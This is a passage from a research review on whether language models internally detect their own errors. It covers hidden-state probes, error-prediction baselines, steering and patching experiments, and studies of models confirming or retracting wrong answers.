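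The training label records only whether the final answer was wrong, so it cannot separate recognizing a mistake from forecasting one. The point at which the probe is applied helps a little to distinguish them. After a finished solution, as in the cow example, the probe may be detecting the written mistake. After the first step, many of the mistakes are still to come, so a successful prediction is probably largely a forecast. In Qwen2.5-3B, the average error scores of right and wrong solutions were furthest apart at the first step. In Qwen2.5-7B, the difference grew from 0.11 to 0.38 over the solution, which fits recognition better, although a forecast can also improve as the solution proceeds.

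Problem difficulty alone can be enough to forecast failure well. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, gave Qwen3-8B 750 easy and 750 hard problems from MATH and trained probes on its hidden states early in the reasoning. After four tokens, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.84, while a baseline combining the model's uncertainty about the next token with the length of the text reached at most 0.59. But the model solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so knowing only which group a problem belongs to would give an AUROC of about 0.77. The probe's AUROC after four tokens was 0.77 within the easy group and 0.72 within the hard group, so it detects more than the two labels. It may still be detecting difficulty, however, because problems within each group also differ in difficulty.

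To control for difficulty, Yuan and colleagues sampled five solutions to each of 50 problems and compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem. Each model produced both right and wrong solutions for only 13 to 24 of the problems. For Qwen2.5-3B, wrong solutions had an average error score of 0.481 and right ones 0.278, a difference of 0.55 standard deviations. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, this corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65, far below 0.95. The difference was 0.63 standard deviations for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.69 for Llama, but only 0.13 for Qwen2.5-14B. (The paper's text gives a range of 0.55 to 0.83, which does not match its table.) For the distilled R1 model, right solutions had higher error scores than wrong ones, by 0.30 standard deviations, though with 14 problems this could easily be chance.

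A second experiment tests the same ability, although the paper presents it as a failed intervention. The researchers sampled up to 12 solutions to a problem and chose the one with the lowest error score. The table shows the share of correct answers with 12 samples.

| Method of choosing | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 56% | 72% |
| Lowest error score | 62% | 70% |
| Most common answer | 75% | 75% |
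| Perfect choice | 88% | 91% |

This failure suggests that the probe is poor at distinguishing right from wrong solutions to the same question. The weakness may be specific to long reasoning or to this probe, since Orgad and colleagues found large gains from a similar procedure on some short factual questions. The failure isn't evidence about whether the signal has a causal role, because choosing among finished solutions changes nothing inside the model.

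A limit on text length may also have skewed the labels. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, found that such a limit can make a model look much less accurate than it is. On GSM8K, 60.6% of answers counted as correct with a limit of 224 tokens, while with 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that a program could extract were correct. Yuan and colleagues list a limit of 512 tokens for the reasoning, and their 72-billion-parameter model solved only 33% of the problems, compared with 62% for the related 7-billion-parameter model. If many of the larger model's solutions were cut off, the probe could have scored 0.977 largely by detecting unfinished text. Yuan and colleagues do not report how many were, so this is only a suspicion.

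### Predicting failure before any answer appears

Kirin's main experiment separates prediction from recognition more carefully. It uses Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter "looped" model that runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. The model received a few facts and rules and had to decide whether a statement was true, false or unknown. In earlier versions of the study, Kirin cut each text at the line labelled "final answer" and described the probe's result as a prediction made before the answer. An audit found that 56% of the texts already stated the correct conclusion before the cut, so the probe could have been checking a stated answer.

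The new version reads only the first 48 tokens and excludes texts that state an answer within them. On the remaining texts, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.515 for a baseline using the probabilities of the tokens the model had chosen. But on a second set of 1,164 questions, the baseline reached 0.681 when it also used simple facts about the question, such as the number of rules and the length of the proof. The hidden states alone reached 0.683. Combining all of these gave 0.734, but the 95% confidence interval for the improvement just included zero.

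Difficulty does not explain the whole signal. When Kirin compared a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe ranked them correctly in 74% of 73 pairs, while the baseline managed 52%. In a later check of 237 pairs, the wrong answer came earlier in the text in 78% of cases. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly but only 52% of the others. Kirin thinks this is consistent with the model hurrying towards a wrong answer. Haste is a property of the reasoning and can be visible before there is any false claim for the model to register. On GSM8K, the probe ranked 53% of pairs correctly, which is indistinguishable from guessing.

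### What a reader of the text can predict

If a classifier can make the same prediction from the visible text, the model has not concealed the information, even if its hidden states also contain it. Kirin therefore trained several classifiers on the question and the same 48 tokens. On the second set, a simple word-frequency classifier ranked 75% of the same 73 pairs correctly, about the same as the probe. DeBERTa, a language model that Kirin fine-tuned for the task, ranked 72% correctly. On the first set, DeBERTa scored 0.770 across questions, compared with the probe's 0.758. Its score fell to 0.523 when Kirin relabelled the answers by the first one the model gave, so text classifiers are not reliable either. But the comparison shows that a probe's apparent advantage can depend heavily on which text classifier it is compared with, so testing a word-frequency classifier on only the first step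 does not establish that the text contains no sign of failure.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested models that wrote conclusions to logical arguments. For a 4-billion-parameter model, ten features of the written answer, such as its length, format and completeness, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for the probe. The wrong answers were easy to spot because they were often fragments or half-finished conclusions. Before the model had written an answer, four measures of the problem's difficulty predicted correctness better than any probe on unfamiliar kinds of argument.

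The same study tested a setting in which the text reveals almost nothing, because the model can answer only "yes" or "no". Qwen3-0.6B judged 1,200 proposed conclusions, half of them wrong, and answered "yes" every time. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. Most of this apparently hidden knowledge was also present in the output scores, since the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" had an AUROC of 0.887. That difference tended to be larger for valid conclusions but was always positive, so the model always chose "yes". Moving the cutoff between the two answers raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%. The probe's AUROC advantage over the output scores was 0.076 in Qwen3-0.6B but only 0.008 in an 8-billion-parameter model.

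These models judged conclusions that someone else had supplied, so the result does not directly concern their own earlier claims. It still shows why researchers should compare a probe's score with the output probabilities as well as with the text.

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, made this comparison systematic. They combined the text of the question and answer, surface features, token probabilities and agreement among repeated answers into one predictor, then measured how much the hidden states added:

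Δ = AUROC(baseline + hidden states) − AUROC(baseline)

They tested a Qwen and a Llama model on two cybersecurity tasks. In one, the model has to give the official identifier of an attack technique or software weakness, and an answer counts as wrong if it contains an identifier that doesn't exist. The other is multiple choice.

| Model and task | Baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
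| Qwen, identifiers | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Llama, identifiers | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 | 0.028 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.807 | 0.039 |

The probe reached a high AUROC of 0.94 but added almost nothing on the identifier task. In Qwen, the identifier the model had written was enough to reach 0.983, which left little room for improvement and partly explains the small gain. For Llama, the hidden states closed about 14% of the remaining gap to a perfect score on identifiers and 17% on multiple choice. On multiple choice, the hidden states alone also slightly outperformed the full baseline.

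Neither task involves a chain of reasoning, so the figures don't translate directly to mathematics, but they show that the gap of 0.197 at the first step could shrink a great deal with a stronger baseline. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that hidden states improved the prediction of correctness by about three percentage points or less over features of the prompt. It also gives a reason to expect small gains. A model's hidden states have to encode whether it will refuse a question, because that is its own decision, but nothing requires them to encode whether an answer is correct, because that depends on the world.

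### Judging intermediate answers

Labeling each answer within the reasoning, rather than only the final outcome, comes closer to testing whether a model recognizes a false answer. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) divided long chains of reasoning wherever words such as "wait" or "alternatively" marked a new attempt. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash extracted the answer in each part and checked it against the known solution. The researchers then trained a small classifier on the hidden state at the end of each part. In many cases, the best classifier was linear.

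For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from R1, the AUROC was 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH and 0.67 on a set of logic questions. The classifier's scores were also well calibrated in most settings, meaning that about 80% of the answers scored at 0.8 were right. A classifier for the original Llama model, which was not trained in long reasoning, performed much worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such training makes the model better at verifying its answers.

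The classifier reads the hidden state after the model has given its answer, so it could be detecting that the answer is wrong, but it could also be detecting that the question is difficult. Most of the reasoning texts that Cheng and colleagues studied contained only one distinct answer. If that also holds here, most of the contrast between right and wrong answers is between different questions. Hidden states were also informative before the model had stated the answer. Accuracy was 79% at the end of an attempt and only 14 points lower a tenth of the way through. The jump near the end is the part most likely to reflect the answer itself, although the last paragraphs of working may contribute to it.

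Zhang and colleagues used the signal to decide when to stop, ending the reasoning as soon as the classifier gave an answer a score of at least 0.85. This used about 24% fewer tokens on MATH, with an accuracy of 88.2% compared with 88.6% for full-length reasoning. Stopping after a fixed number of answers was up to 5 points less accurate for the same length. Stopping once the same answer had appeared twice would be a stronger baseline. The method mainly avoids rechecking correct answers, which doesn't require the model to be able to correct wrong ones.

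### Whether the signal can change the reasoning

Yuan and colleagues call the error signal "diagnostic, not causal" and compare it to a thermometer, which can measure a fever but not cure it. Besides choosing among solutions, they tried steering, asking the model to correct itself, and activation patching.

Their steering formula differs from the constant push described earlier:

h′ = h − α(h · ŵ)ŵ

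Here ŵ is the probe's error direction, scaled to length 1, and h · ŵ is the part of the hidden state that lies along it. The formula multiplies that part by 1 − α, which removes it at α = 1 and multiplies it by −7 at α = 8. When α is above 1, the formula therefore moves states from the "correct" end of the direction to the "error" end, as well as the reverse. Accuracy for the 3-billion-parameter model rose from 53% to at most 56% and fell to 47% at α = 8. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it rose from 60% to 64% at α = 8. The researchers report no comparison with a random direction, and the changes are small enough to be noise.

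Prompting the models to review and correct every solution lowered accuracy by 3 points, to 57% for the 3-billion-parameter model and 67% for the 7-billion-parameter one. When the probe chose between the original and the revision, accuracy was 60% and 70%, the same as with no review. When the researchers asked for a correction only after answers that were actually wrong, accuracy rose by just one point. No error signal could have raised accuracy much more with that prompt, so the experiment mainly shows that these models are bad at revising their solutions. Ye and colleagues got a considerably larger gain with a perfect detector by resampling the faulty step instead.

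For the patching experiment, the researchers used problems that a model sometimes solved and sometimes didn't. They took hidden states from a correct solution and inserted them into a new attempt, either replacing the states already there or blending with them. They also tried subtracting the error direction.

| Change to the hidden states | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 33% |
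| Complete replacement | 35% | 33% |
| Blend with 30% from the right solution | 52% | 20% |
| Blend with 50% from the right solution | 0% | 7% |
| Error direction subtracted, α = 0.5 | 65% | 47% |
| Error direction subtracted, α = 2 | 61% | 47% |

The paper treats the fall to 0% as its strongest evidence that the signal is not causal, but the patch made the model's output incoherent, which would hide any effect of the error signal. A hidden state contains information about the words just read and the words likely to follow, and two solutions to the same problem rarely match word for word. The blend did more damage than complete replacement, perhaps because the average of two normal states can be a state the model never produces.

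Subtracting only the error direction is a more precise test, and it raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 33% to 47%. Yuan and colleagues do not discuss this gain. All the percentages in that column are consistent with a sample of 15 problems, which would mean the model went from five right answers to seven. That difference is far too small to show that subtracting the direction helps, but it also doesn't support the conclusion that the direction has no effect.

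The phrase "diagnostic, not causal" also combines the claim that the signal has no influence on what the model writes with the claim that changing the signal does not make the answers right. The interventions mostly test the second claim. In the weekend project on a distilled R1 model, changing a single direction determined whether the model began to correct itself, but nobody measured whether it solved more problems. A signal could influence self-correction in this way even if the model lacks the ability to find the right answer.

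Later work provides better evidence for the second claim. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-million-parameter model on a number puzzle. The model tries to reach a target by doing arithmetic on numbers from a set of six, and it can backtrack. From 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75, for example, it can reach 425 by computing 10 × 50 = 500 and 500 − 75 = 425. A program can determine at every point whether the target is still reachable without backtracking. The researchers can therefore label the current state of the search separately from whether the final answer will be right.

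Both properties were readable from the hidden states, and the AUROC for the final answer rose to about 0.94 by the end of the text. Their directions overlapped only partly, with an angle of about 60 degrees between them in the parts of the model where they agreed best. So even in this small model, a probe for being on a workable path detected something different from a probe for eventual success. The researchers tried steering with probe weights, with differences between average states, and with a direction optimised to make right answers more likely, but none of these consistently improved the model's reasoning. Kirin also failed to improve the looped model's answers by steering it or by giving it more loops on questions that the probe marked as hard.

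Patching can improve answers in other conditions, however. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, took single hidden states from a written chain of reasoning and inserted them into a prompt that asked the same model for the answer alone. Some of these states led to the right answer even when the chain had ended in a wrong one. For each question, the researchers averaged the states that worked and subtracted half the average of those that didn't. They then turned the prompt's last hidden state to point in the resulting direction without changing its length, which helps avoid the damage that blending can cause. Across 25 tasks, accuracy rose from 46% to 85% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 52% to 86% for Qwen2.5 7B, above the 69% and 77% they achieved with written reasoning.

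This is strong evidence that transplanted states can redirect a model without destroying its output, but much weaker evidence that an error signal can. The researchers needed the right answer to decide which states had worked, so the direction for a question may encode its answer. With a few hundred states to try, some would also produce the right option by chance on a yes/no question. When the researchers averaged the directions over all the questions in a task, accuracy was 46% for Llama and 50% for Qwen, no better than with no intervention.

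## A verdict stored just after the answer

In long reasoning, it is hard to tell whether a probe has detected a mistake or only predicted a failure. Short factual answers make this easier, because each contains a single claim and a probe can read the hidden state immediately after it. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind used such answers to test whether a model judges its answer before anyone asks it to. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B and repeated the tests on Qwen2.5 7B. The hidden state just after the answer predicted very accurately whether the model would call the answer right or wrong, although the model's verdict was often mistaken.

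### First-order and second-order confidence

The study takes its theory from research on human decisions. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, describe a person who has to say whether something is moving left or right. The person's senses supply a noisy number X, which averages 1 for movement to the right and −1 for movement to the left, and the person answers "right" if X is above 0. In a first-order account, confidence comes from the same number. If the noise has variance σ² and both directions are equally likely, the probability that the answer is correct is:

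confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−2|X| / σ²))

With σ² = 1, an X of 0.05 leads to the answer "right" with a confidence of 0.52. Confidence cannot fall below 0.5, because evidence that favoured "left" would have changed the answer too. So the person can be unsure, but can never conclude that the answer they just gave is probably wrong.

Detecting an error requires information that did not go into the answer. Suppose a second, independent reading of −1.2 arrives after the person has said "right". Adding the two readings gives −1.15, and the chance that "right" was correct falls to 9%. Fleming and Daw call a model that uses such later evidence postdecisional. In their second-order model, the process that judges the answer has its own evidence, which is partly correlated with X, but no direct access to X. It uses this evidence and the answer to infer how reliable the decision was, much as one person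 might judge another's decision.

The DeepMind researchers treat the probabilities of the answer's tokens as a language model's counterpart of X. They had the models always write the most probable next token, so these probabilities favoured the chosen answer by design. They argue that a first-order model would then have no basis for detecting an error, but this is strictly true only when there are two possible answers. The most likely answer to an open question may have a probability of just 30%, and a first-order model could correctly call it doubtful, although it could not name a better one. A better test is whether the language model's verdict depends on information that the token probabilities lack.

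### Why the newline can hold a judgement

The researchers looked for that information in the hidden state at the newline after the answer. Their prompt gives the question, then the words "Your answer:" and the model's answer, then a newline and an instruction to verify the answer. Causal masking prevents hidden states from depending on later tokens, so the state at the newline can combine the question with the finished answer but can't reflect the instruction. Any judgement stored there was therefore formed before the model read the request to verify. However, the label "Your answer:" comes before the newline and might lead a model to expect a check.

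A model can fail to produce the right answer and still judge correctly that the one it gave is wrong. The researchers compare this to the difference between recall and recognition, since someone who cannot remember a name may still recognise that a suggested name is wrong. To answer, the model has to retrieve a fact from the question alone, but at the newline it only has to assess whether the question and the answer fit together.

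Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, had already found that Gemma uses this newline when it states how confident it is. They copied the newline's hidden state from a question the model had answered with low confidence into one it had answered with high confidence, and the stated confidence fell. Copying in the other direction raised it. Both shifts were larger than those caused by copying between questions answered with similar confidence, so the newline must carry information about confidence as well as about the content of the answer.

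The same researchers then blocked attention between particular tokens to trace how information about confidence reaches the rating. When they stopped the token that produces the confidence rating from attending to the question and answer, the rating changed in about 10% of cases, no more than in a control. When they stopped it from attending to the newline, the rating changed in about 21%. Stopping the newline from attending to the answer had a similar effect, but in earlier layers. Information about confidence therefore seems to pass from the answer to the newline and then to the rating. In a longer prompt, cutting off the newline made no difference, probably because the information could pass through the roughly one hundred tokens in between.

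Token probabilities explain little of this signal. Together, six measures based on them accounted for 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the model's hidden state at the newline accounted for 38%.

### Answering, verifying and correcting

In the main experiment, Gemma first answered 7,227 TriviaQA questions in a few words, without reasoning, and chose one of ten confidence levels from "No chance" to "Almost certain". It then judged whether each answer was correct, Y or N, in a new prompt containing the question and the answer. In a third prompt, which added this verdict, Gemma was asked what it believed the correct answer to be.

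Gemma's first answer was right 75.5% of the time. It confirmed 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. Its rejections were much more informative than its confirmations. About 85% of the answers it rejected were wrong, while about 18% of those it confirmed were wrong, compared with 24% of all its answers. Qwen's first answer was right 58.5% of the time, and it confirmed 95% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones.

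In the third stage, Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of the wrong answers it had confirmed. About a third of these changes produced a right answer, and overall accuracy rose to 79.2%. The researchers argue that, because the models never sampled at random, any improvement must come from the judgement at the newline giving new weight to other answers. But only the first prompt forbade reasoning, and the second answers, given in the third stage, often contained some. This extra text could have produced part of the gain on its own.

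Gemma may confirm so many of its own errors because it favours its own work. To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o write wrong answers to 1,929 of the questions and asked Gemma to judge them, presenting each as "the candidate's answer". Gemma accepted 31% of the plausible answers, 11% of the clearly wrong ones and 2% of those from an unrelated field, compared with 59% of its own errors on the same set of questions. This comparison does not isolate favouritism, because Gemma's own errors are all on questions it got wrong, while most of GPT-4o's are on questions Gemma can answer.

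*Verification Mirage* (2026) makes a closer comparison, using questions about medical images. Six models judged the same set of candidate answers, which were not labeled with the model that wrote them. On average, the models favored their own answers more when those answers were wrong. A likely explanation is that the gap in knowledge that causes an error also makes the error look right. In Fleming and Daw's model, this corresponds to a high correlation between the evidence behind the answer and the evidence used to judge it. As that correlation rises, the judge detects fewer errors, and at a perfect correlation with equal noise it detects none.

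### What the newline predicts

The DeepMind researchers trained linear probes on the hidden state at the newline, about halfway through Gemma's layers and somewhat later in Qwen's. They compared each probe with a baseline that combined the available outward signs, such as token probabilities and stated confidence. For predictions about the second answer, the baseline also included how strongly the model had favoured Y over N. The table gives AUROC.

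| Prediction | Gemma, baseline | Gemma, probe | Qwen, baseline | Qwen, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict, all answers | 0.908 | 0.986 | 0.860 | 0.961 |
| Verdict, wrong answers only | 0.715 | 0.958 | 0.646 | 0.917 |
| Whether the model changes a wrong answer | 0.901 | 0.921 | – | – |
| Whether a changed wrong answer becomes right | 0.475 | 0.614 | 0.575 | 0.679 |

The results for wrong answers are the best evidence against a first-order account. Among Gemma's errors, token probabilities predicted the verdict with an AUROC of 0.53, where 0.5 is chance, and stated confidence reached 0.70. The probe reached 0.958, although a plot in the same paper gives 0.892 for what appears to be the same separation. With either figure, the model's verdict depends on information that is missing from the token probabilities and only partly reflected in its stated confidence.

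This rules out the simplest first-order account, but it does not establish the second-order account, although the researchers claim it does. A postdecisional model, in which evidence keeps accumulating after the answer, also allows error detection. Fleming and Daw distinguish the two by whether giving an answer changes a person's confidence even when no new evidence arrives. The DeepMind experiments do not include such a test.

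Question difficulty could also influence the verdict. The researchers controlled for this with a probe on the third token of the question, which has little chance of detecting difficulty because most of the question comes later. They also sampled 20 answers to each question from Gemma and used the share that were right as a measure of what it knew. A probe for this measure pointed in a direction almost at a right angle to that of the verdict probe (cosine similarity 0.007). A later paper, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), adds a better control using a newer model, Gemma 4 31B. Kumaran asked the model whether it wanted to stand by each answer or withdraw it. A probe at the end of the question predicted this decision with an AUROC of 0.68, and a probe just after the answer reached 0.94, so much of the signal arises only once the model has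 answered.

The most surprising result is in the last row of the table, which covers the 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed. Nothing in Gemma's outward behaviour predicted which changes would succeed. The probe did better, though at 0.614 its signal is weak. The researchers interpret this signal as information about whether the model knows enough to fix its answer. The probe might instead be detecting easier questions, which a model is more likely to get right on a second attempt. The researchers did find that the newline improved predictions after they accounted for the results of the 20 random answers. But the baseline in that test already had an AUROC of 0.915, which suggests that the test covered all answers, most of which were right from the start and stayed unchanged.

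Predictions of success were much better on MNLI, where the model must say whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The AUROC was 0.862, but a model that rejects one of the three labels has only two left to choose from. The probe for correctable errors did not transfer between the two tasks in either direction. The verdict probe transferred well from MNLI to trivia, with an AUROC of 0.934, but poorly from trivia to MNLI, with an AUROC of 0.587.

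### Restoring and removing the signal

To test whether the newline affects the verdict, the researchers first removed the answer from the model's view. They replaced the vectors of the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, then restored one original hidden state at a time. They measured the result with d′, a standard measure of how well someone tells two kinds of case apart:

d′ = z(share of right answers confirmed) − z(share of wrong answers confirmed)

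The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of 0 means the model confirms right and wrong answers equally often.

| Restored hidden state | Best layer | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.09 |
| Last token of the answer | 15 | 1.23 |
| Newline | 30 | 0.89 |
| Last token of the prompt | 35 | 1.25 |
| *Original prompt, nothing removed* | – | 1.17 |

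Restoring the newline alone recovered 74% of the lost ability, calculated as (0.89 − 0.09) / (1.17 − 0.09). Restoring the next token recovered none of it, although a probe could also predict the verdict at that token.

The test shows that the newline's state is enough to restore most of the verdict, but not that the model needs it. To check whether it does, the researchers left the answer in place and replaced single hidden states with an average. Replacing the newline's state had no detectable effect at any layer. Replacing the state of the answer's last token reduced d′ to about −0.2 in the layers up to the middle of the model, but the model still performed well when the replacement was made at layer 30 or later. At layer 27, d′ was 0.82 when only the answer token's state was replaced and 0.31 when both were. The two tokens apparently hold overlapping copies of the verdict, so the model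 can do without the newline's copy as long as the answer token's is intact. Each replacement affected only one layer, so later layers could have rebuilt some of the information it removed.

The answer token holds both the answer and any judgement of it, so the effects of removing it are hard to interpret. Results at the newline are easier to interpret, but restoring it might also bring back information about the answer itself, from which later tokens could work out a verdict. The swap experiment on stated confidence is evidence against this being the whole explanation, because the transplanted state came from a different question. The paper does not report the same swap for verdicts.

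### Errors the model endorses

Because the probe learned to predict the model's verdict, its high AUROC among wrong answers means that it separates errors Gemma will label incorrect from errors it will label correct. The probe's score had a correlation of 0.91 with the strength of the verdict but only 0.46 with whether the answer was right. Errors that Gemma labels correct usually score about the same as right answers, so the experiment does not show that Gemma internally registers them as false.

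Some of the endorsed errors that Gemma went on to change are partial exceptions. The probe predicted which endorsed errors Gemma would change with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.556 for the baseline, so some endorsements evidently came with detectable doubt. But doubt is weaker than a judgement that the answer is false, and asking a model what it believes the correct answer is may itself encourage it to change its answer.

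Training a probe on whether answers are right does not necessarily solve the problem. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, examined cases where the truth and the model's verdict conflict, using four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Lu sorted answers into four groups: right and endorsed (A), right and rejected (B), wrong and endorsed (C), and wrong and rejected (D). From the average hidden state μ of each group, he calculated two directions:

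verdict direction = [(μ_A − μ_B) + (μ_C − μ_D)] / 2

correctness direction = [(μ_A − μ_C) + (μ_B − μ_D)] / 2

Each formula compares answers that differ in one respect while holding the other fixed. Lu fitted the directions on mathematics and tested them on questions about film actors, and vice versa. In all eight tests, the verdict direction ranked endorsed answers above rejected ones better than chance, while the correctness direction scored below chance. Even a direction fitted to the difference between right and wrong answers, with no information about verdicts, ranked endorsed errors above rejected right answers.

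Lu kept only confident verdicts and questions that the model had answered both rightly and wrongly, so the results do not show how common such conflicts are. They also concern transfer between subjects, and a correctness direction may still work within one subject. But they give a reason to doubt that a probe trained on right and wrong answers is detecting truth, even if it works on new material. The model's verdict usually agrees with the truth, so a probe can score well by following the verdict.

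Kumaran's later study of Gemma 4 points to the same conclusion. The hidden state after the answer predicted whether the model would stand by it with an AUROC of 0.94 but predicted whether it was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66, and the directions for the two predictions were almost at right angles. The gap between the two scores alone does not prove that the signal tracks something other than truth. If a model estimates its chance of being right poorly and withdraws every answer that falls below a cutoff, the estimate will predict its decisions perfectly but correctness badly.

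To separate these possibilities, Kumaran took the confidence that four models stated in words and removed the part that token probabilities could predict. Across eight combinations of model and dataset, the remainder predicted whether the model would withdraw its answer, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but it predicted correctness only at about chance, with a median of 0.49. Some of the stated confidence therefore seems to reflect a readiness to stand by the answer that has little to do with whether it is true. This interpretation assumes that token probabilities are a good measure of the model's evidence. Kumaran supports that assumption by showing that they predicted correctness better than stated confidence did.

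The roughly 540 errors that Gemma rejected are the closest evidence here of a gap between what a model registers and what it writes. In these cases the answer was false, and a signal that Gemma would reject it was present before the instruction to verify. But the researchers read that signal when they showed Gemma the answer again in a new prompt, not when Gemma first wrote it. Gemma also had to give a verdict immediately instead of continuing from the wrong answer, so the experiment does not show whether the signal would persist through further text, whether the model would build on the error anyway, or whether it would take the answer back without being asked.

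## Why models seldom take back wrong answers

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* located a signal just after a model's answer that predicts how the model will judge that answer when asked. Yang and Jia studied what a model does when nobody asks. Their experiment is the most direct test of whether a model registers that its answer is wrong without saying so, because it measures stored knowledge, momentary belief and retraction for the same answers.

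The study used two kinds of questions that models often get wrong. One kind asks for a person with a given profession and birthplace, such as a writer born in Oran, Algeria. The other asks for the celebrity child of a named parent, such as Joe Jackson. Models find this second kind hard even when they can name the celebrity's parents.

As in the Hillary Clinton example, Yang and Jia kept a wrong answer only if the model's answers to separate questions contradicted it. They then prefilled the model's turn with the wrong answer and let the model continue. The test is less artificial than one with inserted errors because the false claim comes from the model itself. The model could stop after the name, add details about the person or say that the answer was wrong. Llama 3.3 70B judged whether each continuation contained a retraction, and its labels matched a manual check in 77 of 80 cases.

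| Model | Birthplace questions: wrong answers retracted | Precision | Family questions: wrong answers retracted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.8% | 90% | 14.8% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.2% | 88% | 2.9% | 97% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 13.2% | 99% | 1.5% | 88% |

Precision is the share of retractions that concern a wrong answer. The models seldom retracted, but when they did, they were usually right to.

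These rates vary with the model and the wording of the question. Llama 3.1 70B retracted 53% of its wrong answers to birthplace questions, twice the rate of the 8B model. Wording mattered even more. The 8B model retracted 46% of its wrong answers when the question began with "Can you name", but only 6% when it ended with "Just name one". The model's stored knowledge was the same in both cases, so a low retraction rate is weak evidence of what a model knows.

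### Mistaken belief or silent knowledge

There are two competing explanations for why models seldom retract wrong answers. One is mistaken belief, in which the model's internal state represents the answer as true at that moment, although the model would reject it if asked separately. The other is silent knowledge, the only one of the two that involves a gap between what the model registers and what it writes, because the internal state marks the answer as false while the model continues anyway.

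To decide between the two explanations, Yang and Jia trained linear probes on 2,400 examples from other question sets, none involving retraction, labelled by whether the answer was correct. They then ran the probes on the wrong answers described above and on a set of right answers. If silent knowledge is the explanation, the probes should score wrong answers as false whether or not the model retracts them, whereas if it is mistaken belief, they should do so mainly when the model goes on to retract them.

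In all three models, the probe predicted whether the model would retract an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, even though it was trained on correctness labels. The same was true of the 70B model, although its probe predicted retraction less well. Yang and Jia conclude from these results that a model fails to retract a wrong answer because it internally believes the answer.

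Ordinary uncertainty does not explain the result. For Llama 8B on the birthplace questions, the average uncertainty over the answer's tokens predicted retraction with an AUROC of 0.518, where 0.5 is chance. Disagreement among five sampled answers was also a weak predictor, at 0.533 for the individual answer and 0.505 for the question as a whole.

### Changing the belief at one token

Yang and Jia then steered the models at the last token of the answer, using a truth direction from the same outside data and a limited range of layers (6 to 14 in Llama 8B). Across the six combinations of model and question set, steering towards "false" raised the share of wrong answers retracted to between 70% and 93%, while steering towards "true" lowered it to 3% or less. Steering had a similar effect with the changed wording, "Just name one", where it raised Llama's retraction rate from 6% to 89% when directed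 towards "false" and lowered it to 0.2% when directed towards "true".

So the direction has a causal role, but the push towards "false" made Llama reject right answers almost as readily as wrong ones. On birthplace questions, where the researchers aimed for equal numbers of right and wrong answers, precision (the share of retracted answers that were wrong) fell to 52%. If the numbers were equal, the model retracted about 87% of its right answers, compared with 3% before. The push therefore seems to make the model reject an answer whether or not it is right. If it only helped the model act on knowledge that an answer was wrong, the model should have kept its right answers.

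Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, found that corrections made after a user objects are unselective too. After each multiple-choice answer, the user wrote that it did not seem right and asked whether the model was sure. Answering without reasoning, Qwen3-4B abandoned 6.1% of its right answers and corrected 13.8% of its wrong ones. Steering it to keep its answers stopped it from abandoning right ones but also cut corrections to 1.5%.

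Yang and Jia made steering more selective by using a separate probe to classify each answer as right or wrong, then pushing Llama towards "true" or "false" accordingly. The model retracted 74% of its wrong answers, with a precision of 81%.

### From the answer to the retraction

Pushing the model towards "true" or "false" affects later text in two ways, the simpler being a change in whether it keeps writing. When pushed towards "true", the model is more likely to end its reply after the name, before it can retract the answer, while a push towards "false" tends to make it add details, such as the person's birthplace, that can show that the answer conflicts with the question.

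Yang and Jia tested how much depends on stopping by adding the word "is" after the answer, which made the model continue the sentence. This alone raised Llama's retractions on birthplace questions from 26% to 57%, but it made almost no difference on family questions and did not help Qwen or OLMo on either kind. Stopping early is therefore only part of the explanation. When they added "is" and also steered Llama towards "false", retractions rose to 97% on birthplace questions and 82% on family questions.

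The rest of the effect passes through attention. When a model computes its next token, each attention component combines information from earlier tokens j:

output = Σ a_j v_j

The attention weight a_j determines how much token j contributes, and the value vector v_j is the content it contributes. Steering towards "false" slightly increased the attention weight on the answer, by 0.03 to 0.04 on average. It also changed the value vectors, because the model computes them from the hidden states that steering altered.

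Yang and Jia used activation patching to separate the two changes, copying either the attention weights or the value vectors from a steered run into an unsteered one. They copied the weights from the 48 attention heads (separate attention components) that had changed most. The table shows the share of wrong answers retracted on birthplace questions, with "is" added.

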